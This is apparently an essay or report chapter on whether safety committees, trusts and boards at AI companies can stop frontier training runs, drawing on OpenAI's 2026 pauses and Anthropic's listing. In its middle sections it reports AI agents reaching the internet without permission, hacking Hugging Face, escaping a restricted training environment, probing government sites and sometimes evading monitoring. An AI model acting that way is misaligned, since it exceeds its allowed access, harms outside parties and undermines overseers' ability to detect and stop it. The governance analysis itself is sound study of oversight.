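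Meta's arrangement with the Oversight Board is close to a private veto in legal form. A similar trust could contract with Meta to review models, but the Oversight Board has no such contract. Meta also gave up far less than it would by accepting a veto over models, because restoring a deleted post costs it almost nothing, while cancelling a training run might waste a large sum spent on computing.

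### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, which is similar to a Delaware PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 2024. By then, Musk had sued OpenAI for abandoning its own public purpose.

The change removed a stated duty to the public but probably altered few decisions, because Musk controlled xAI before and after. In its 2025 risk framework, xAI made "risk owners" within the company responsible for particular dangers and did not create an independent committee.

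The rocket company SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026. Musk also runs and controls SpaceX, so the takeover gave no one new the power to refuse him. It moved the AI work into a much larger business, whose directors also oversee rockets and satellites.

### Design choices that create a veto

In a paper written before Anthropic announced its Trust, Schuett and colleagues set out the choices a company faces in designing an ethics board. They use the term for any group intended to promote ethical behaviour at the company. Four of these choices help explain what the committees at Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI lack.

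A board's legal form matters most. An internal board is part of the company, so management or the directors can disband it at any time, whereas an external board is a separate legal entity with a contract. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to accept an external board, because it would reduce the companies' own power. Google's response to DeepMind supports that expectation.

The second choice is whether decisions bind the company. An internal board can hardly enforce anything against its own employer. A contract can make an external board's decisions binding, but Schuett and colleagues point out that a company that defies them faces, at worst, legal liability for breach of contract. OpenAI's arrangement goes further on paper, because the Foundation can also replace the directors who broke the agreement. Schuett and colleagues mention letting an ethics board appoint company directors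 only as an idea for later research, but Anthropic announced such a power a few months later.

The two groups differ less clearly in who controls their membership. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a board choose its own new members and that nobody be able to remove a member over a substantive decision. Anthropic's trustees do choose their successors. But the OpenAI Foundation's board can replace members of its safety committee, so in that respect the committee's independence is no better protected than that of Google's reviewers. Google's reviewers also depend on the company for their salaries and promotions.

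Safety committees without a veto may have more resources than bodies with one. Google's responsibility team has about 90 people, while OpenAI's Foundation has no publicly known staff dedicated to overseeing the business. A body with full authority to refuse a model may still have too few people to judge whether it should.

### The case for advice

Schuett and colleagues think the main advantage of an internal board is that its members hear things outsiders do not. They know which engineer ran a test and can ask informally whether the result worried anyone. An external board depends more on what the company sends it, and executives can leave out bad news, send it late or bury it in a long document.

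Executives also have less reason to hide a problem from someone who cannot block their plans. Sam Altman might have been more open about safety approvals with advisers than he was with directors who could dismiss him. But advisers cannot punish an executive who misleads them, so openness depends on the executive wanting their help. A contractual right to information, like the one the chair of OpenAI's safety committee has, seems more reliable than an executive's goodwill.

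Internal advisers can also act faster. The Oversight Board's rules require eight weeks' notice for an in-person meeting and, except in an emergency, two days' notice for a remote one. Google's reviewers can meet the same afternoon. Early advice can change the design of a training run before anyone has spent much money on it. A researcher may also accept a colleague's suggestion more readily than an order from a trust.

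In one case at DeepMind, a committee's advice was useful. Schuett and colleagues report that an internal review committee played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. But AlphaFold was a scientific tool that DeepMind could release carefully without losing much, and there is no public record of an advisory committee stopping a frontier model that management wanted.

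Advisers can still resign in public if management ignores them. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an AI ethics board of eleven outsiders. In 2022 it announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine members resigned. Axon halted the project as the resignations became public. Individual resignations may achieve less. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned in June 2026 over Google's contract with the Pentagon after months of arguing against it inside the company. By Nolan's account, his arguments had no effect.

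## What it takes to stop a training run

Stopping a training run takes the same steps whether a company answers to a trust, to a committee with a veto or to nobody outside management. A warning sign appears, and a staff member recognises it. The news reaches people with the authority to stop the run, and they decide to use it. Management passes on the order, engineers shut down the jobs, and nobody restarts them until the problem is fixed. If any step fails, the training continues. OpenAI went through most of these steps in the summer of 2026 and published an unusually detailed account.

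### Why training is harder to forbid than release

A release happens on a particular day, so a committee that has to approve it can put it on an agenda. The company also cannot easily go ahead in secret, because customers notice a release.

Training happens in stages rather than on a single day. In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it then attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. The company may add new tasks for months afterwards, or copy the model and train each copy differently. An order to stop training has to specify which of these activities it covers, or researchers may honestly disagree about whether an experiment violates the order.

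Outsiders also cannot see when training begins. In May and June 2026, OpenAI started RL runs on several research models that it never meant to release. One of them was mainly responsible for that summer's most serious incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A committee that reviewed only models due for release would not have examined that model.

Internal use raises the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that some staff were already using a model for long tasks when it failed in ways the company's tests had not caught, so OpenAI withdrew access, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

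A board that reviewed only the largest training runs to save time could miss models that advance the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 computing operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that public estimates of the computing used had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than extra computing power to recent gains in capability.

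California's law on frontier AI uses 10^26 operations as its threshold. A board that borrowed this number would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some of the ones it most needed to see. It could set a lower threshold, but it would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved, and would then have many more runs to review. A better rule would require a review when a model passes a test of dangerous abilities, whatever its size. The size of a planned run is still useful because the company knows it before training starts, whereas test results come later.

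### Noticing a warning and recognising it

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, happened in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills. By then, staff had been seeing signs of trouble for weeks.

In late May a team saw an agent communicating and reaching the internet in ways OpenAI had not allowed. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, fixed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt the service. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the intrusion into Hugging Face followed within days. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected its agents to the attack, which Hugging Face had already made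 public.

About eight weeks passed between the first observation and a full understanding of it. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the agents' communications or grasp their significance. To them, the crash may have looked like an ordinary security problem that they had solved. The company's employees collectively knew more than any of the people deciding whether to continue.

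Not For Private Gain argues that the incident was foreseeable and avoidable, and quotes an employee who admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The May observation looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to excuse, because responders had already tied suspicious activity to the same tests and the agents had since brought down a service. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

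OpenAI used software to monitor models' written reasoning on many of its training runs, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough time for an engineer to pause a test, but probably not for a committee of part-time directors to meet, read the evidence and vote.

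OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all RL training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. But monitors may miss some behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers instructed the Astra model to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. In such a case the first step fails because nobody receives a warning.

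Recognizing danger also depends on having people whose job is to look for it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Its head of safety systems did announce his departure that month, days before the attack.

### Getting the warning to the committee

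There is no public evidence that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee knew about the warning signs before the attack. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, it said it was "regularly briefing" the committee on its new security controls and their effects. A week later it promised to go over its findings with the committee after completing the review. Both statements describe OpenAI telling the committee what other people had found and done. The committee may also have asked hard questions or demanded changes, but OpenAI has not said so.

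OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour. They produced 91 pages, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. This period was sensible for studying the attack, but it left out the decision not to stop the tests, as well as late May and June, when somebody could have warned the committee.

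The agents' activity on another website shows how long such news can take to get out. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by the agents on a little-used German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting its models' misbehaviour. Public disclosure would help the committee only if the company had failed to tell it privately, and by then it would probably be too late to stop the run.

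Staff can fail to report a problem without meaning to hide it. An engineer who thinks a strange result has an innocent explanation will want to check before troubling the directors, and so will the engineer's manager. Each delay may be reasonable, but together they can last for most of a training run. A reporting rule therefore has to specify in advance which results go to the committee, even when nobody is sure yet what they mean.

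### Who decides under the safety frameworks

Under the safety frameworks published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, management makes the first decision about whether work on a dangerous model can continue.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. The company's *Preparedness Framework* lets company leadership approve or reject the recommendations, while the Safety and Security Committee "provides oversight of these decisions". Stokel-Walker reports that Sam Altman, as chief executive, or someone he designates decides whether to release a model, and that the committee can veto the decision.

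The framework does cover training. If a model under development reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability, OpenAI must put adequate safeguards in place whether or not it plans to release the model. But the framework did not specify those safeguards, because OpenAI expected to update it before any model became that dangerous. Astra reached the Critical level in hacking before that update. Not For Private Gain complains that the company then had to improvise, though some improvisation was probably unavoidable because nobody had seen such abilities before.

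In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it complies with California's law and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the first. The new framework leaves out the promise to stop further development at the Critical level, and it no longer makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding when a model has crossed a threshold. It also applies mostly to models that OpenAI makes available outside the company.

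When OpenAI (2026) announced its new Frontier Governance Framework, it said the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The Frontier Governance Framework says the older one can go beyond the law and does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power. OpenAI has therefore not withdrawn its promise to stop. But that promise appears only in the older framework, while California can fine a company for breaking the framework it publishes under the state's law. The new framework, which is narrower, would have helped little in July, because the model mainly responsible was for internal research only.

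Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause training unilaterally. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, had committed it to pause if a model's abilities outran the company's safeguards. Kaplan told TIME that stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone. The company also argued that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the strongest security might be impossible without government help. According to TIME, the new policy promises a delay only if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

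A rule to stop training at a set threshold works badly if experts can disagree about whether the same test results show that the model has reached it. But that uncertainty could equally justify stopping earlier, while the experts find out. Anthropic instead gave its own leaders more discretion.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement in November 2026 that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the dropped commitment. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed the statement, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

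The old commitment was less binding than this criticism might suggest, because Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no veto. Still, the new policy makes it harder for the trustees to get a run stopped. Under the old policy, they could ask the directors to hold management to its published promise. Now they have to persuade the directors that stopping is right, with much less written policy to cite.

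Under an earlier version of the policy, the chief executive and the safety officer decided on deployments together. Kaplan, a co-founder, became the safety officer in 2024. The company's prospectus for its stock market listing does not seem to move such decisions to the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" in it to defer to the directors about releasing a dangerous model.

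In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. The company concluded that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in the report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Google DeepMind's framework is the least specific about who decides, since it leaves approvals to an unnamed internal body. It does not require Alphabet's directors to approve a training run.

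### Who ordered OpenAI's pause

OpenAI stopped several things in the summer of 2026, and news reports often treated them as one pause. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down a service that its training runs relied on, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. That pause had begun by 30 July, when Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

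On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It separately held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August.

OpenAI made most of this public on 18 August. Its announcement uses "we" throughout and never identifies who gave the order. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources to safety. According to Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development*, Altman told Heath it was "a good time to slow down" and attributed the decision to research observations showing "various degrees of misalignment".

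Management almost certainly made the decision. Altman described it as the company's own decision, the framework gives such decisions to the company's leadership, and OpenAI described the Safety and Security Committee only as receiving briefings. But no public document names the person who gave the order. The committee may also have pressed for a pause in private, much as its informal requests had delayed some releases.

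The pause, which OpenAI said caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", is therefore good evidence that a company's managers will sometimes stop valuable work for safety, but not that an outside body could have made them stop. The two-week pause began before OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level. The managers seem to have reacted instead to an embarrassing attack on another company. A committee that saw the danger earlier would have had to persuade them without such an attack to point to.

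*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the pause affected "some aspects" of training, a narrower scope than some headlines implied. Smaller runs continued, partly to test the new safeguards.

### Shutting down the jobs

Engineers carry out an order to stop a training run. Large runs use many computers, and related jobs may be testing copies of the same model elsewhere, so someone needs to know where everything is running. On 20 July OpenAI avoided having to track down each job by shutting down a service that many jobs needed, which was quick but also interrupted harmless work.

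OpenAI then adopted a more precise procedure. For the most serious alerts, monitoring software calls in safety, security and research staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, and they do not need permission from Altman or the committee first. This gives them more immediate power over a training run than most of the directors discussed so far have, though management can change the procedure and decide when work resumes.

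A real incident soon tested the procedure. On 20 September, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a human acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the staff exceeded the limit by about two hours.

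Every step before the shutdown had worked. A board that received a report on the incident could easily have concluded from the first two facts that OpenAI had the matter under control. The board would have needed to ask when the computers actually stopped.

By November OpenAI said it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It also said jobs would stop automatically if monitoring detected that a model in training had reached the internet. A committee could ask the company to demonstrate both controls on a harmless run, since an untested control is of limited use to directors who may need it only once.

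### Keeping the run stopped

A stopped training run is easy to resume because the company saves copies of the model during training, and researchers can continue from the latest copy once they have permission. Whoever orders a stop therefore needs to specify who can approve a restart and what that person or body must see first.

OpenAI seems to have lacked clear rules for stopping a training run. On 26 August it said that its largest planned RL run was still on hold and that it was working on clearer rules about "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". The run restarted two days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that new safety and security requirements were in place by then and that the company was still holding back some smaller experiments. It does not mention who approved the restart or whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the evidence.

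The people who approved the requirements seem to have belonged to the company that wanted the run to continue, though the requirements may have been good. A committee with a veto over restarts could have examined the new safeguards before the run resumed, without any emergency. The company would have had to make its case while the computers were already idle, and any delay would have kept the run stopped.

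The September model escaped twenty-three days after the restart, and OpenAI again paused the training of its latest models, along with evaluations and all tool use by its most capable models. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again. It also decided to start a new run rather than resume training the escaped model. Retiring a model is the most lasting kind of stop, although researchers keep what they learned from it.

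A stop that applies to one model may hardly reduce the total amount of training. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the 7 August restrictions, the computing power assigned to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers found other uses for the chips, and the computing power assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

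Halting only one model is reasonable if that model is dangerous and the others are not. It also costs the company less than a broader stop, so managers have less reason to resist. But suppose a committee is worried about a training method that makes models deceptive. If it halts only the model in which the problem appeared, researchers could immediately apply the same method to another model without violating the order. To prevent this, the order would have to name the method.

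### A warning on day 10

An example shows how much of a training run can pass while a warning moves through these steps. Suppose a run takes 90 days and uses computing power at a steady rate. A committee meets every four weeks, on days 0, 28, 56 and 84. On day 10, a test suggests that the model is trying to get around its restrictions. The committee eventually decides to stop the run, and engineers stop it the same day.

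| How the company handles the warning | Committee decides | Training stops | Share of run finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff report it at once for the next meeting | Day 28 | Day 28 | 31% |
| Staff take three weeks to understand it | Day 56 | Day 56 | 62% |
| Staff take three weeks, and the committee then asks for more tests | Day 84 | Day 84 | 93% |
| An automatic report leads to an emergency meeting within three days | Day 13 | Day 13 | 14% |
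| A standing rule pauses the run until the next meeting | Day 28 | Day 10 | 11% |

Everyone in the example acts reasonably. Three weeks is well under half the time OpenAI took to understand what its staff had first seen in May, and a careful committee should ask for more tests. But by the time the committee refuses, the run is almost over, and the company will find a nearly complete model much harder to give up than one that is 11% complete.

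The dates of the meetings matter less than the time staff take to recognise the problem. If they report it immediately, the wait for a monthly meeting is at most 28 days and averages two weeks. The committee would then stop the run when it was between 11% and 42% complete, depending on the meeting dates. Weekly meetings would shorten the wait, but they would not help if engineers thought the warning unimportant and did not report it for eight weeks.

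Automatic reporting deals with that problem. The test software sends any result above an agreed level to the committee's chair and the engineers at the same time. The chair only has to be able to ask what the result means and call a meeting. But the chair will receive many false alarms, and a part-time director with no staff may start to ignore them.

A standing stop rule is an instruction, approved in advance by the committee, that engineers must pause a run when a particular result appears. OpenAI's 30-minute procedure is similar, but there is no public evidence that the committee approved it or controls the restart. Under a standing stop rule, training stays paused while people deliberate. In the table's last row, the committee still decides on day 28, but training has been paused since day 10.

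Stopping delays the run needlessly if the warning turns out to be false. A run that waits from day 10 to day 28 finishes on day 108 rather than day 90. Three waits of average length would add six weeks, and management would soon ask for a less sensitive trigger. Combining a standing rule with an emergency meeting avoids most of this delay, because the run stops at 11% and a false alarm adds only three days. The company can also use the idle chips for other work, as OpenAI did.

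The best arrangement depends on the kind of danger. If directors are worried about what customers might do with a finished model, a decision on day 28 may be early enough, since nobody outside the company has the model yet. If the model can do harm during training, even an emergency meeting may come too late. OpenAI's agents did most of their damage to Hugging Face in about four days, and a committee that met on the third day would still have been reading about the first. Only an automatic stop, or engineers with permission to act alone, can deal with a danger that fast. The committee's role is to set the rule for stopping in advance and to control the restart.

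OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. This requirement could give a committee more control. If the committee had to approve such a document every 30 days, the run in the example could not get past 33% without its agreement, even if no alarm had sounded and nobody had reported anything. The company would have to persuade the directors to let training continue, and training would stop if the directors could not agree.

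## Whether staff, investors and rivals would let a stop last

Even if a committee sees the right test results and orders a halt in time, and the engineers carry it out, the run may resume three weeks later under new directors, or at another company that has hired the team. Economists call a threat or promise credible if the people who must carry it out will still gain by doing so when the time comes. An order to stop training is credible in this sense only if staff, investors and suppliers do better by accepting it than by leaving, suing or replacing the body that gave it.

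### When an uncertain stop is worth ordering

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety committee worried about a training run values a stop that lasts at 10 and letting the run continue at 4. It values a stop that others reverse at 0, because the company then trains the model anyway and the committee has lost its standing. If p is the probability that a stop lasts, ordering one is worth 10p on average, so the committee should order one only if p is above 0.4.

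If a rival would hire the team and continue the work, perhaps with weaker safeguards, the committee might value even a lasting stop at only 3. That is less than the 4 it assigns to letting the run continue, so it should not stop the run even if it is certain that an order to stop would hold.

The committee's decision depends on the value of a lasting stop (L), of allowing the run (A) and of a reversed stop (R), and on the probability that a stop would last (p). If L is greater than A, the committee should stop the run when p is above (A − R) / (L − R).

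| Situation | L | A | R | Stop must last with probability above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 10 | 4 | 0 | 40% |
| Reversal also costs the committee its members | 10 | 4 | −2 | 50% |
| Even chance that a rival continues the work | 6.5 | 4 | 0 | 62% |
| Rival certain to continue the work | 3 | 4 | 0 | No probability is enough |
| More dangerous run, no rival | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10% |

A weak body might therefore reasonably save its stop order for an extreme case, where even a small chance of success justifies trying. But rivals weaken this strategy too, because a very dangerous model is dangerous whoever builds it. A rival therefore reduces the value of a stop most in the extreme cases the body was saving its order for.

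The model treats p as a fixed number, but p depends on what people expect of one another. An engineer who thinks her colleagues will stay has little reason to leave, while one who thinks they are all going to a competitor has a strong reason to join them, so the same order could hold or collapse. The model also covers only one decision, although a committee that never acts gives managers reason to ignore it next time. It leaves out the possibilities that managers who fear a stop might fix the problem before anyone orders one, and that the committee might be wrong about the danger.

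### Amoral drift

In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies shed their social commitments. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, sets out their reasoning. When a company avoids a profitable but harmful practice, a bidder who plans to adopt it can offer a high price for the company's shares. Small stockholders may dislike the practice, but they sell because they know their few shares will not decide the outcome. If enough of them sell, the bidder takes over the company. Directors who want to keep their jobs therefore adopt the practice before any bidder appears.

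Founders can prevent outsiders from buying control by keeping votes away from ordinary stockholders. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general votes, so nobody can buy control of the company without their agreement. Being a public benefit corporation also helps a company resist a takeover, because its directors need not accept the highest bid. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, points out in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that Twitter's directors did not have that freedom when Elon Musk made his offer.

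*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against ordinary stockholders, who can only vote, sue or sell, when the greater threat came from employees and computing suppliers. These "superstakeholders" (the chapter's term) can cripple an AI company by withdrawing, and both companies also gave them shares. An employee on a plain salary would usually prefer a cautious employer, because a failed gamble could eliminate their job while a successful one would mostly enrich the owners. Shares give the employee part of the gains, and a skilled AI developer can easily find another job if the gamble fails.

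The chapter presents its explanation of the events of November 2023 as speculation. Later testimony partly supports it. Fear that the company would collapse clearly motivated people, but so did loyalty to Sam Altman. Drift also hasn't been quite as unstoppable as the chapter suggests. OpenAI tried to end its nonprofit's control, but two attorneys general prevented it.

Soon after Altman's return, Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard Law School professor, applied Hart and Zingales's idea to AI companies in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). According to Board Agenda, he concluded that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to shut it down. He thought good corporate governance could help for a while, but that only governments could manage catastrophic risks in the long term.

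The risk in Tallarita's account and the chapter's is that mission-minded directors will do too little. Fried and Reiter (2026) warn in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that they may also do too much. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and protected the brand's social mission. In July 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The next year Unilever gave the licensee a permanent right to sell the ice cream, so the directors' decision entrenched the sales they had wanted to end.

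Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's 2023 dismissal of Altman as the same kind of failure, because he ended up staying and several safety-minded researchers eventually left to start competitors. This example is less convincing because they assume that the directors acted at least partly over safety. The company's investigators and Emmett Shear denied this, and Fried and Reiter concede that the real motives may have been different. There are also only two cases. But the Ben & Jerry's case shows that a reversed decision can leave a body worse off than if it had done nothing. In the model, this makes R negative and raises the probability the body needs.

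### Staff with shares

Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That is an average of about $44 million each. If the total includes the seven founders, whose stakes are worth more than $20 billion each, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million. Holdings differ widely between early and recent employees, but a stop would reduce the wealth of many of the people who would have to carry it out.

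Employees might still obey a stop, because leaving also costs them money. Their shares typically vest, or become fully theirs, over several years, and they forfeit any unvested shares when they quit. An engineer with $5 million in unvested shares who expects a stop to lower the share price by 10% would expect to lose $500,000 by staying and all $5 million by leaving, unless a new employer made up the difference. A competitor might do so if it badly wanted a whole team.

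In 2023, OpenAI's staff feared losing a share sale they had been waiting for. Anthropic is now listed, so its employees can sell on the stock market, and those other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. An employee who has already sold shares has less to lose from a stop and less reason to fight it, but can also afford to resign, and would keep any vested shares.

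Anthropic's staff may be able to resist a stop without the threat to resign that OpenAI's employees had to make in 2023. Tallarita told NPR that Anthropic's founders and employees might join forces against the Trust even over a delay of a couple of months for more tests.

### Investors and lenders

Outside investors have lost their most direct way to overrule Anthropic's trustees. Before the listing, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. NPR reports that ending it now requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Trustees who want to survive an unpopular stop therefore need to keep at least one founder on their side. If all seven turn against them, the shareholder vote may offer little protection, because the founders would have a majority if their own votes count.

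Investors can also get their way without outvoting anyone, by refusing new money. Fried and Reiter attribute OpenAI's attempt to restructure partly to the Japanese investor SoftBank, which made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing its capped-profit company. OpenAI's earlier investors had received a written warning to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", but some of them still campaigned for Altman's return in 2023. Such a warning makes it harder for investors to claim that a stop cheated them, but they still want to avoid the loss.

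A listed company's share price reflects investors' views of it every day. Tallarita expects that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt its profits, the share price will react and investors will press the company to change course. Investors cannot vote the trustees out, but even if the directors ignore them, a lower share price makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reduces the value of the shares with which it pays its staff.

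Lenders' interests differ from stockholders' because a lender gets back only the loan and interest if a risky model succeeds, while a stockholder's potential gain has no limit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* makes this point about suppliers who wait for payment, and it also applies to banks. A lender might welcome a halt to a model that could bring ruinous lawsuits, but not a halt so long that the company could no longer pay its debts.

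Anthropic's October filing included $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, puts the company's total commitments at roughly $900 billion, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. The amount due in those twelve months averages about $194 million a day, and Anthropic owes it whether or not it is training a particular model.

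But Anthropic also expects to keep about $117 billion from selling shares, enough to make payments at that rate for about twenty months without any revenue. During a stop, it could still use most of the computers for customers or for other models. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it loses billions. Investors who have accepted that might tolerate another two months. They would be much less patient with a halt that made them doubt Anthropic would need all the computers it has ordered.

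### Suppliers who are also shareholders

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, by Zinner's figures, and both rent computing power to it. Seven companies bought shares privately alongside the public offering: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Most of them sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers Anthropic loans to help it pay the rent on that equipment, and has bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock.

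In a long stop, a supplier that owns shares would lose both future orders and money on its stock. These shares carry no general votes, so a supplier's power comes mainly from its contracts, which cover matters such as when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses rent payments. AMD, for example, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and deployed its chips, and has paid half. A stop that delayed the installation of new chips could also delay the remaining $2.5 billion, though that would matter little to Anthropic. Zinner cautions that these contract rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

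Dependence on one supplier is more dangerous. Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. Anthropic has several suppliers, so no single one has that much power over it. Google both owns shares in Anthropic and competes with it, so a stop would lower the value of those shares but help Google's own models catch up.

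### Customers and rivals

Customers would probably object less to a halt in training than to a halted release, because they can keep using the models they already have and may not know that a new one is in training. They would lose patience once a competitor offered something clearly better. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, might lead American companies to rethink some of their safeguards. A board that ordered a long stop would face the same pressure.

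Rivals are harder to deal with because the company has no authority over them. Fried and Reiter expect companies without such guardians to rush into any profitable work that a guarded company abandons. They also think OpenAI's directors may decide against cancelling a project for fear that engineers would take it elsewhere. They add that the public now gains less when OpenAI alone holds back, because its competitors have caught up with or overtaken it.

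A rival that hired the engineers could not always continue their work immediately. The half-trained model belongs to the company that stopped, and copying it would be theft, so the engineers would have to start again with new computers and whatever they remembered. In 2023 Microsoft was an unusually good destination for OpenAI's staff because it already ran OpenAI's computers and had a licence to its technology. Moving elsewhere might delay a team by several months. That would help a committee that only needs time for tests, but not one that wants nobody ever to build the model.

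### OpenAI without a listing

Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI had delayed its own listing. Its staff still depend on private sales to turn their shares into cash, and a few large investors can attach conditions to new funding, as SoftBank did. Going public would weaken both kinds of pressure, but it would add a share price that falls within minutes of bad news.

The best time for the safety committee to establish its authority is probably before the listing. A prospectus that clearly described the committee's power to stop training would let investors decide what to pay for shares with this risk. Investors who learned of the power only when the committee used it would feel deceived. OpenAI could also ask the attorneys general to relax its 2025 commitments if the structure deterred buyers.

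### Why a stop might hold anyway

Staff may support a stop if they understand the reason for it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's managers paused valuable training, at what the company called great cost, and there was no public sign of a staff revolt. Employees had just seen the company's agents break into another company, so few needed persuading that something was wrong. But Altman supported that pause, so it is weaker evidence of how staff would react to a stop that the chief executive opposed and told them was a mistake.

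Founders may also share the body's aims. Morley and colleagues, who were Anthropic's lawyers, trace the Trust to the founders' "deep commitment" to social good. The founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment, and said, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." Breaking this promise would embarrass him because he made it publicly, in front of investors.

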